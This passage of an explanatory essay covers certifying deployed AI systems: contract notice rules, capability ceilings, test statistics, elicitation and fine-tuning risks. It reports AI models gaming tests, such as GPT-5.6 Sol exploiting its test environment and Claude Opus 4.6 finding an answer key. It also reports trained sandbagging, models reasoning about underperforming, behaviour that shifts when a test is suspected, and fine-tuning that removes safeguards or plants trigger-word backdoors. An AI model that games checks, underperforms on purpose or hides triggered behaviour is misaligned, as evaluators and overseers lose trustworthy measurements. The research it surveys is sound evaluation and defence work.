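# Certifying that a deployed AI system's capabilities and permitted uses will not change

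## What the certificate promises and how a deployed system can change

A certificate for an AI system is a signed statement to an outside party that the system has stated properties and will keep them for a stated time. Most of the difficulty comes from the claim about the future. A tester can measure a system on a given day, but the certificate also covers the months after the test, when the system's maker may update it, connect it to other software or lose track of what customers do with it.

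Certification usually involves a third party. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, quotes a definition in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. A company that certifies its own product is not independent, so the recipient needs other reasons to believe the certificate.

### Who asks, and why ordinary approvals fit badly

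Buyers currently make the most concrete demands. On 19 October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, put into effect a contract clause on large language models, the kind of AI behind chat assistants. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new solicitations and that officials may add it to existing contracts. It covers assistants, chatbots and document tools wherever government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor may be responsible for meeting the requirements even when another company controls the underlying model.

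Regulators want something similar. NTIA holds that companies should keep proving their claims throughout a system's life, and cites a comment that audits before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings. Insurers have an interest too, because they set a premium for a system that may change before the policy is renewed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) adds academics, as well as AI companies that want to know their competitors are not cutting corners. An appendix discusses arms control, where the party to be convinced is another state.

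Approval regimes for ordinary products assume that units of the same design are alike, so an inspector can test one kettle and the result covers the next hundred thousand. For *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 auditors, engineers and researchers about how this approach applies to AI systems. One audit manager told them that finding a system fine once gives no assurance that it will stay fine. A consultant, speaking about the future, said "we hope and pray". The interviews date from late 2022, when, according to the interviewees, organisations typically coped by not retraining their systems at all.

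That option is less available now because many buyers use models that someone else runs. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governable Individuals*, an essay about robots, that providers retire and replace their models on their own schedules. The model can change while the product name stays the same, without anyone breaking a promise. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise finds that certification based on a single pre-deployment snapshot is poorly suited to systems of this kind.

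### The parts of a system

The developer is the organisation that trains the model and issues the certificate. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, and is often the developer's customer. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, differs in defining a "provider" as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. Such a provider may certify a model whose weights it has never controlled.

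Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Training sets them, and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, changes them. Almost everyone uses a model as part of a system, which combines the model with a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same weights can be far more capable in one harness than in another.

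Using more computing power when the model runs has a similar effect. A developer can let a model reason at greater length, or have it try a task many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a task on one try in ten, the tries are independent, and the harness can identify a correct solution. With ten tries, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, without any change to the model's weights.

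Where the model runs also affects what a developer can promise. A hosted model stays on the provider's or a cloud company's computers, and customers reach it over a network. The developer keeps control of it, and can therefore promise far more than it could about an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. The deployer of an open-weight model can keep its own copy unchanged, but the developer has no control over other people's copies. Customers of a hosted model cannot see what is running, so they have to take far more on trust unless there is attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software and weights a computer is running.

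### Two claims

Consider a public employer that buys a hosted assistant for 5,000 staff for 24 months. The developer trains the model, runs it, and signs a certificate with two lines:

The certificate promises two things for 24 months. The first is that the assistant will stay below a stated score on a named cybersecurity test. The second is that people will use the assistant for drafting and summarising, and never for ranking staff.

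The first line is a capability claim, in which the developer states as fact an upper limit on how well the system can do something. The employer has reason to care about this limit because an assistant that can read staff files and is good at breaking into computers is a liability if someone misdirects it. The second line is a use claim, in which the developer promises how people will behave.

Either claim can fail while the other holds. The assistant might exceed the cybersecurity limit while every employee keeps using it to draft letters. Or a manager might paste in twenty appraisals and ask the assistant to rank them. The assistant need not change for this to happen, since a model that can summarise an appraisal can very probably compare two of them. Testing the model therefore cannot establish the use claim. That takes evidence of what people did, or a control that prevents other uses.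 Qin and colleagues draw a related distinction between what an agent will choose to do and what it has the authority to do. They argue that months of good behaviour cannot rule out that its authority has widened unnoticed.

The use claim is also odd because the developer is vouching for the behaviour of people who work for the customer. The customer's staff, or a regulator acting for them, therefore have more reason to doubt the claim than the customer does.

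Developers have more influence over the approved use than this suggests, because under the European Commission's text a system's "intended purpose" depends on what the provider writes in its sales material as well as in its instructions. A developer whose brochure advertises insights into staff talent has contradicted the second line of its own certificate. The Act also has a term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The manager with the appraisals seems a fair example.

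Some buyers would rather have no claim about permitted uses. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an early draft of the GSA clause licensed the government to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the agency pulled back from this only in its June version. The final clause still overrides any conflicting terms of service.

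### Three meanings of "fixed"

A developer who promises that a system will stay fixed may mean no change at all, no change beyond a stated bound, or no change without notice and a new test.

The simplest promise is that nothing will change, but a developer can make that promise only about the system's parts, not about every output. Even when the weights, harness and settings stay identical, the answers can differ, because computers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reports that re-batching an unchanged model on open-ended chat changed the substance of 11–21% of its responses.

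Freezing a system's parts also does not guarantee steady performance. Brecker and colleagues cite a model that the grocery service Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020 because the pandemic had changed how people shopped. Such a drop is a serious problem for a promise that a system will remain good enough, but a smaller one for a ceiling like that in the example, because a test with fixed questions does not change when the world does.

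The second meaning allows change up to a limit, and the limit can apply to different things. The example certificate limits a score. A developer could instead limit how much the system's behaviour departs from what the customer had before, which is what Usama and Qadir try to make certifiable. Before training an update, the developer declares a region E of inputs where behaviour is supposed to change, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can redraw it later. Afterwards an auditor runs the old and new models on the same traffic and counts the decisions that differ outside E. The update passes if

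P(the two models decide differently | the input lies outside E) ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance such as 5%. The procedure caps the chance of passing an update that exceeds the tolerance. The developer also has to report how much traffic E takes in, because a region containing every possible input would pass automatically and mean nothing.

A cap on total change would not serve the same purpose. In one update, the declared region held 8.9% of traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of decisions there, as intended. That is 2.1% of all decisions, before counting any changes outside the region. A tight cap rejects useful updates, and a cap loose enough to allow them leaves room for undeclared changes.

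Their measurements, made on models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights and mainly with multiple-choice questions, are discouraging for ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model for one domain or policy by the common method of training a small set of added weights, only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed were inside the declared region. Average scores did not reflect how many decisions changed outside it. One medical update raised accuracy outside its region by 1.1 points while changing 9.9% of the decisions there. Training the new model to keep the old one's decisions on other prompts brought many updates under the 5% tolerance, and a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled samples were enough to confirm this. But no update passed on open-ended chat. The assistant in the example produces open-ended text when it drafts and summarises, so bounding the change in its test score looks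 feasible, but bounding the change in its overall behaviour does not yet.

Under the third meaning, the certificate regulates the procedure for making changes rather than limiting the changes themselves. The GSA clause comes close to this. According to Legal 500, a contractor must give 30 calendar days' written notice before a material change such as adding or replacing a model. When an outside provider retires a model, the contractor has five business days from the provider's notice to pass it on. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds a seven-day deadline for reporting changes that materially increase bias, weaken safety guardrails or degrade performance. The government may run its own automated assessments and may suspend use at any time, but this right to test is weaker than a guaranteed new test. The seven-day deadline, as FedScoop describes it, also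 applies only to changes that make the system worse. A better harness that helped the assistant find security holes, with its guardrails intact, might not have to be reported under that deadline. A buyer who wants a ceiling on capabilities therefore has to ask for notice of improvements as well.

### When a certificate is credible

A certificate is credible if someone who does not trust the developer can check it, and if the developer would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Brundage and colleagues address the first condition by defining a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. "Our assistant scores below the stated limit on this test, in this harness" is a verifiable claim, while "Our assistant is safe" is not. They also concede that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would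 not be enough without outside bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Detection and penalties depend on each other. Suppose the developer gains G by breaking the promise, the customer detects a breach with probability p, and the developer loses L if the breach is detected. A purely self-interested developer keeps the promise only if p × L is greater than G. If customers detect one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain. If they can never detect one, no penalty is large enough. Developers also care about their reputations, and some would keep their word regardless, but a customer who does not trust the developer cannot count on that.

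### Four routes of change

A system can depart from its certificate by four routes:

- The weights change, because the developer fine-tunes the model or swaps it for another.
- The surroundings change, when the same model gets new tools, a better harness or more computing power.
- The system changes itself by storing memories, writing skills for later use or learning from its users.
- People put an unaltered system to a new use.

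*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, new tools and changes to scaffolding (the harness) as changes that can each invalidate earlier evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds online adaptation, new tasks and new users, and warns that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure". For example, an assistant that has exceeded its cybersecurity limit may still draft letters exactly as before, so people relying on the certificate may not notice that it no longer holds.

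The route by which a system changes does not show whether anyone intended the result. Brecker and colleagues sort changes by cause into accidental changes, changes through updates and changes by design. A single retraining can fit more than one category, as when new data meant to improve a system also introduces a bias that nobody noticed. Under EU law, an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed may count as a "substantial modification".

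With notice periods like the GSA's available as a model, the developer in the example can add a third line:

> 3. The developer will change neither the model nor its harness without 30 days' written notice and a new run of the test.

This covers the first two routes, provided the employer can tell that a change has happened. It doesn't cover an assistant that accumulates its own memories, or the manager with the appraisals.

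## Stating a capability limit and testing it

The first line of the example certificate promises that the assistant will stay below a stated score on a named cybersecurity test. Two competent testers could test the same assistant against that line and reach opposite verdicts, because it leaves them too many choices. A capability claim that an outsider can check has to name:

- the exact system, meaning the model version and whatever filters or safety training come with it
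- the tasks, down to the edition of the test
- the scoring rule, including what happens to an attempt that breaks the test's rules
- the harness that runs the model
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether one success among them is enough
- the effort spent on elicitation, which is the work of bringing out the best performance a model is capable of, by prompting, tools or fine-tuning
- the date of the test

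The exact system matters because safety training can lower a model's score without lowering its capability. A model that refuses to attack a server fails the task just as an incapable model does. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite work in which small changes of phrasing made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. A capability ceiling that depends on refusals is therefore only as reliable as the refusals. The date matters even if the system never changes, because testers could only have used the elicitation methods known by then.

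### How the scoring rule can decide the result

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, published three readings of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This capability measure is the time people would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time, not how long the AI can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

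GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its usual harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

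| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; the estimate is beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose OpenAI had certified a time horizon below 24 hours without naming a scoring rule. It could have cited 11.3 hours to show that the claim was met, and a critic could have disputed this by citing either of the other figures. Even under the standard rule, the interval extends to 40 hours, so the evidence would not have established the claim with 95% confidence.

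METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgement seems reasonable, but it relies partly on evidence from the model's developer, and a certificate could not cite it as a measurement.

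METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but it errs in the developer's favour when used to test a ceiling. A model that breaks into its test environment to steal the answers has shown something very close to the skill that the employer in the example wants to limit. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research test it was taking and used the ability being tested to find the answer key.

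A cybersecurity ceiling should count stolen answers as successes, or at least report the score with and without them. Stealing an answer may be much easier than solving the task, so counting thefts can overstate what a model can do, but the developer can repair the leak and run the test again. The recipient of a certificate has no such remedy if the ceiling is too low because the testers threw out the most alarming attempts. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to record both.

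METR did the test under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Anyone relying on a test report should find out who could have stopped its publication.

### What a run of failures proves

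If a model fails every trial, it is tempting to certify that it cannot do the task. The statistics support something weaker. Let p be the chance of success on a single trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of seeing n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

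The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 failures and no successes, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be zero, but it could also be just under 1%, and testers can't tell which without more trials. A single success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To be 95% confident that a user with 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need to see about 5,800 failures in a row. The claim should therefore state the number of attempts, which should reflect how often real users could try.

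The trials also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 attempts, but if a task is beyond the model, the second attempt adds little information. An average can also mislead, because a model with a 1% success rate might have a small chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in a hundred and never solve the others. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success only in the first case. Testers should publish results for each task so that readers can see which pattern applies.

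This kind of counting is impractical for very small risks. Levy and Perl give the example of aviation, where a flight-critical function may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this from operation alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and that a statistical tool then estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. The tool makes small random changes to an input, records the score the network gives its highest-scoring wrong answer, fits a bell curve to those scores and estimates the chance of an error from the curve's tail. On aviation networks of 300 neurons, small enough to check exactly, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. However, the method only works if the scores fit a bell curve, and Levy and Perl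 acknowledge that they do not always do so. They also exclude deliberate attacks, because the tool treats failures as random events.

The 3/n bound has the same gap, which is serious for a certificate. Here p is the success rate of one model with one method, namely the testers' prompts in the testers' harness. Suppose they try one approach 300 times without success, and a user later finds a prompt that works half the time. The bound was correct for the testers' approach but didn't apply to the user's, and more repetitions would not have helped. Users also search for a method that works rather than sampling at random, and they can share what they find.

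### Capabilities that the testers did not find

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers obtain from a model and the best it could deliver. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) describes this gap by distinguishing between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, provided the prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Testers may fail to find a suitable prompt even when one exists, so prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and showing that a capability limit holds requires an upper bound.

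Few natural examples of hidden capabilities were known, so Greenblatt and colleagues created some. They fine-tuned models, mostly of about 7 billion weights, to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tested methods for recovering the hidden performance without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the lost performance each one recovered.

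Fine-tuning the locked model on good demonstrations recovered most of the lost performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject often restored performance in others, in some cases even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the performance. Without any demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

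These results are encouraging for testers who can demonstrate the task, but less so for those who can't, which may be most testers once models exceed them. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that real hidden capabilities may depend on context in more complicated ways than a simple password lock does. In a small-scale experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

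#### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it hides its capabilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the UK's AI Security Institute, examined whether auditors could detect this. A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to confuse the auditors. A blue team, not knowing which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models.

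In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It said it was confident that Cedar was the only one that should be deployed, but Cedar had learned to imitate an actual smaller model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The team was also suspicious of Yew, a copy of its small trusted reference model padded with layers that did nothing. The padding made Yew look bigger than it was, so the team expected more from it.

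Training helped, although the blue team still got only two of the five right. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the test fully restored Cedar's performance. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking test where Oak was sandbagging, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 from Oak's own trigger. Honest models sometimes improved too, including one that gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so an auditor can't take an improvement as proof of sandbagging.

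That ambiguity matters less when setting a ceiling. If one demonstration can raise a score by 10 points, the model can reach the higher score, and the developer should certify against it whether the model was concealing its ability or simply needed an example. It matters more that the demonstration had to come from the right kind of task, since training on other tasks did not reliably expose a model like Oak that underperformed selectively. Taylor and colleagues also caution that both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and that one blue team and ten models across the whole project are too few to calculate detection rates.

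Later work has found weaknesses in elicitation by reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on particular kinds of task, then tried to restore the ability by rewarding success. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, so it cannot restore an ability that the model consistently avoids using. It worked on models that had been weakly trained to underperform, but not on strongly trained ones. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples restored the ability even in the strongly trained models, and monitoring software could also detect the deliberate underperformance. Jang and colleagues also examined current frontier models, which they had not trained to underperform. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back if they had enough information about their training, but they were less inclined to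 act on that reasoning.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* deals with testers who are less capable than the model they are testing. The Decoder's article *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes another contest between two teams. One team trained an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. The other team tried to recover the model's full performance with help only from much weaker models, and succeeded by combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. According to a summary from MATS, a research programme involved in the work, neither method was reliable alone, and the combination works only if the model cannot distinguish training from deployment. A model that can tell them apart may perform well during training and go back to sandbagging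 afterwards.

#### Recognising a test

Anyone issuing a certificate therefore has a practical reason to ask whether models can tell when they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, searched models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of episodes in which the model controlled a robot continuously. Most of the episodes with these signs came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% where it didn't.

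That difference concerns safe behaviour, and a model that acts more carefully under observation is not necessarily hiding a skill. The effect wasn't consistent either. In one episode, a model suspected a test and considered that refusing might be correct, but it noted that the operator's instruction was explicit, guessed that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it. The method can also detect only the suspicions that a model writes down, and the GPT models in the study rarely returned any reasoning.

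Testers also disagree about how to measure whether a system recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six approaches on open models and found that their results were only weakly correlated. A certificate that reports "no sign of test recognition" therefore has to specify which measure the testers used. The paper recommends rewriting test items to resemble ordinary use and varying their format. For the assistant in the example, testers could embed some of the cybersecurity tasks in what looks like routine office work. If the assistant did better on those than on the obvious test items, its official score would be too low.

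*The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a capability score. The claim includes the conditions under which the evidence holds, which makes the certificate less impressive but more accurate.

### How far proof can go

Tests can miss a capability, so a mathematical proof that a model lacks it would be better. There are strong results on the obstacles to such a proof and on ways around them, but neither kind applies neatly to a large language model.

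One obstacle is that a model can contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that testing can fail to detect backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The most general version of the theorem assumes that digital signatures exist which no efficient algorithm can forge. A dishonest trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier and make the backdoor respond only to inputs with a valid signature. An auditor who can submit inputs and see outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, because finding one would amount to forging a signature.

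Under a stronger version of the theorem, even an auditor who has the complete network and its training data cannot detect the backdoor. This version applies only to certain simple networks with randomly chosen internal features, and it relies on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has shown the same for the way developers train today's language models. The theorem also concerns what a dishonest developer could do, and is no evidence that an honest developer's model contains a backdoor. But the employer in the example can only query a hosted assistant, so if the developer wanted to hide a hacking ability behind a signature, the employer could not expect to find it by testing.

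Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, address a different situation, in which a developer honestly tries to remove a skill from a network and wants to prove that it is gone. They prove that no finite, deterministic test using only inputs and outputs can establish this across a continuous range of inputs. Any finite set of test inputs leaves gaps, and one can always construct a network in which the skill survives inside a gap. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help. In their demonstration, the edited network passed a test on a grid of 40,401 inputs, but a mathematical solver then found an input on which the skill still worked.

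Ordinary training can produce the same problem without anyone intending it. Among 160 small networks with four or five inputs, Uddin and colleagues found three that passed every test but still had the skill on some inputs. Two million random inputs failed to hit the regions where the skill survived, which by the 3/n rule puts those regions below 1.5 millionths of the input range. The theorem doesn't rule out random testing, because random testing shows only that a surviving region is probably small. That may offer little assurance about a capability ceiling, since a user who knows where to look doesn't search at random.

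The theorem also does not apply to a solver that examines the network's weights, and such a solver can prove that the skill is absent everywhere in the stated range. The largest network for which Uddin and colleagues completed such an exact proof was a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models. It had two attention heads, the components that relate one part of the input to another, and represented each token, or unit of input, with 8 numbers, whereas commercial models use thousands. The solver ran out of time on a network with two heads, 16 numbers per token and slightly longer inputs.

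An approximate method worked on a two-layer transformer that represents each token with 64 numbers. The method never certifies a false claim but can fail to certify a true one. Its guarantee covered only slight disturbances to the network's internal representation of an input, and replacing a single token moved that representation about 324 times as far as the certified distance. The skills in these proofs also have exact definitions, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. The ability to break into a computer has no such definition, so it is unclear what a proof that a system lacks it would have to establish, and faster computers would not resolve that. Testing is therefore the only option for the example certificate.

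### Certifying a score or a ceiling

A developer can certify either a test result or a limit that the system will not exceed. If "The assistant scored 8% on 1 December 2026" was true when the developer signed it, it stays true whatever users discover later, so the employer bears all the risk from better elicitation. Certifying that "The assistant will stay below 20% for 24 months" shifts much of that risk to the developer, who therefore needs a safety margin before signing.

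Testers have no accepted formula for the size of the margin, but they can start from their own results. Suppose the cybersecurity test has 300 tasks, the assistant gets ten attempts at each, and ordinary prompting yields a score of 5%. After a serious effort at elicitation, the score rises to 8%, or 24 tasks. If the 300 tasks are a random sample from a larger collection, the 95% upper bound, allowing for sampling error, is about 11%. A ceiling of 20% leaves nine more points for undiscovered methods, three times what the testers gained through elicitation.

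A nine-point margin might not be enough. Oak's score rose by about 35 points after training on one demonstration, so a ceiling based on its ordinary performance would have been far too low. The developer can protect itself better by doing the strongest elicitation, including fine-tuning a copy of the model, before setting the ceiling, so that the margin has less to cover. Raising the ceiling to 90% would also make the claim safer to sign, but the employer would learn almost nothing from it. The limit is useful only if it is below the level at which the employer would start to worry. If the best measured score plus a realistic margin is above that level, the developer should not sign.

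With illustrative numbers, the first line of the certificate becomes:

> 1. For 24 months, the named model version, in the named harness and with its filters off, will score below 20% on the 300 tasks of the named cybersecurity test. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, even by breaking the test's rules. The limit applies to any tester who spends up to 400 person-hours on elicitation, using any method, including those published after signing. On 1 December 2026, testers who spent 200 person-hours and fine-tuned a copy of the model reached 8%.

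The employer can check this only if its chosen tester gets the same access from the developer, including access to a version without filters. If that tester reaches 23% in the fourteenth month, the claim is false, even if the developer has not changed anything.

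## Preventing changes to the model's weights

The test score in the first line of the certificate applies only to the weights that were tested. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so certifiers have to establish who can fine-tune the model and what they could gain by doing so.

### What fine-tuning does cheaply

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Someone who wants to fine-tune it supplies prompts together with the answers they want. The training software measures how improbable the model finds those answers, then adjusts the weights slightly to make them more probable. Each adjustment is one step. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

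−Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ),

where the sum runs over the training examples. With natural logarithms, an answer that the model considers 1% likely adds 4.6 to the total, and one that it considers 90% likely adds about 0.1. The procedure is the same whether the answers are helpful or harmful.

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after it has learned much of what it would need to answer them. Fine-tuning can undo this with little effort because it only has to make the model answer instead of refusing, and the change carries over to requests that were not among the fine-tuning examples. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

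Ten examples can be enough to teach a model a general habit of obedience, but not a subject it never learned. For that, someone has to find or write material that covers the subject, then train the model on enough of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between propensities, such as a willingness to comply, and precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. The paper proposes this distinction as a hypothesis that would reconcile the results of several experiments.

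Taylor and colleagues found in their sandbagging experiments that it can also take little effort to bring out skills that a model has but doesn't show. The example certificate allows for this, because its ceiling covers what the model can do with the filters off and what testers can get from a copy they fine-tune. It does not yet deal with someone adding new hacking ability to the version the employer uses.

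### A hosted model with no fine-tuning on offer

If the developer hosts the model and offers no fine-tuning, normally only its own staff and anyone with deep enough access to the cloud company's machines can alter the weights. The developer knows about its own deliberate changes, and can detect unauthorised ones if it keeps a fingerprint of the approved weights and checks the running copy against it. The customer sees neither the weights nor the fingerprint, so it would have to detect a secret change some other way.

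Refusals and filters are most useful when users can reach the model only through the developer's interface. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which led the study of the same name, argues that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only in this setting.

Theft removes that advantage. Someone who copies the weights can do whatever they could do with an open-weight model, including fine-tuning it without any filter or monitoring. The developer may never find out, because copying leaves the original in place.

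The employer's assistant stays the same after a theft, so a claim about that assistant can remain true. A broader claim, such as telling a regulator that the model cannot give hackers much help, would no longer be safe to rely on. The theft also puts the employer at more risk, because a thief can experiment on the stolen copy for months, unobserved, and then use whatever prompts worked on the employer's assistant. A certificate should therefore specify whether it covers only the copies that the developer runs or every copy in existence. The developer can promise to guard the weights and to report any theft it discovers, but it can't honestly promise that no theft will happen.

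### A hosted model that customers can fine-tune

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads training examples, the developer runs the training on its own computers, and the customer gets access to the new version without receiving its weights. The developer knows that the new version exists and can inspect the uploaded examples, but it doesn't automatically know how the training changed the model's behaviour.

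Qi and colleagues tested this in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning service, and on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. These are the shares of responses that received the worst possible rating before and after fine-tuning:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
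|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The Alpaca and Dolly results are a bigger problem for certification because they show that a customer can weaken the safeguards unintentionally, which a developer can't prevent by banning malicious customers.

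Screening the data did not solve the problem either. OpenAI's deployed checks did not stop any of these fine-tuning jobs. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 as a judge flagged all 100 examples in an openly harmful set, but it flagged none of the obedient-persona examples. Mixing 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones reduced the rate of worst-rated responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

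Testing each fine-tuned version before release can miss harmful behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request ended with three "magic words". On ordinary test prompts, 4.2% of its responses received the worst rating, and this rose to 63.3% when the words were added. An auditor who didn't know the words would have found the model nearly as safe as the original.

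The models in this study are old, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the attacks before publication so that the company could respond. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about a current service. They also measure how often the models complied rather than what they were able to do. However, a developer that accepts outside training data still gives its customers some influence over the weights.

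For a capability ceiling, it makes sense to treat every fine-tuned version as a new, uncertified model. The developer can test it the same way as the original, including by fine-tuning a copy, and then decide whether to certify it. The employer in the example need not worry about other customers' versions, because the developer serves them separately and the employer's version stays the same.

### An open-weight model

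Anyone can alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot know who has done so. The developer also cannot recall the model once people have downloaded it, as the University of Oxford notes in announcing the *Deep Ignorance* study. Developers who want some control over a model after release have to build it into the weights beforehand.

#### Safeguards that resist removal

One approach is to train a safeguard to survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that already has a safeguard, such as training that disrupts its handling of weapons-related material. They then simulate attackers. In each round, their method (TAR) fine-tunes the model on restricted material as an attacker would, measures how much ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.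 The method looks for weights θ that minimise

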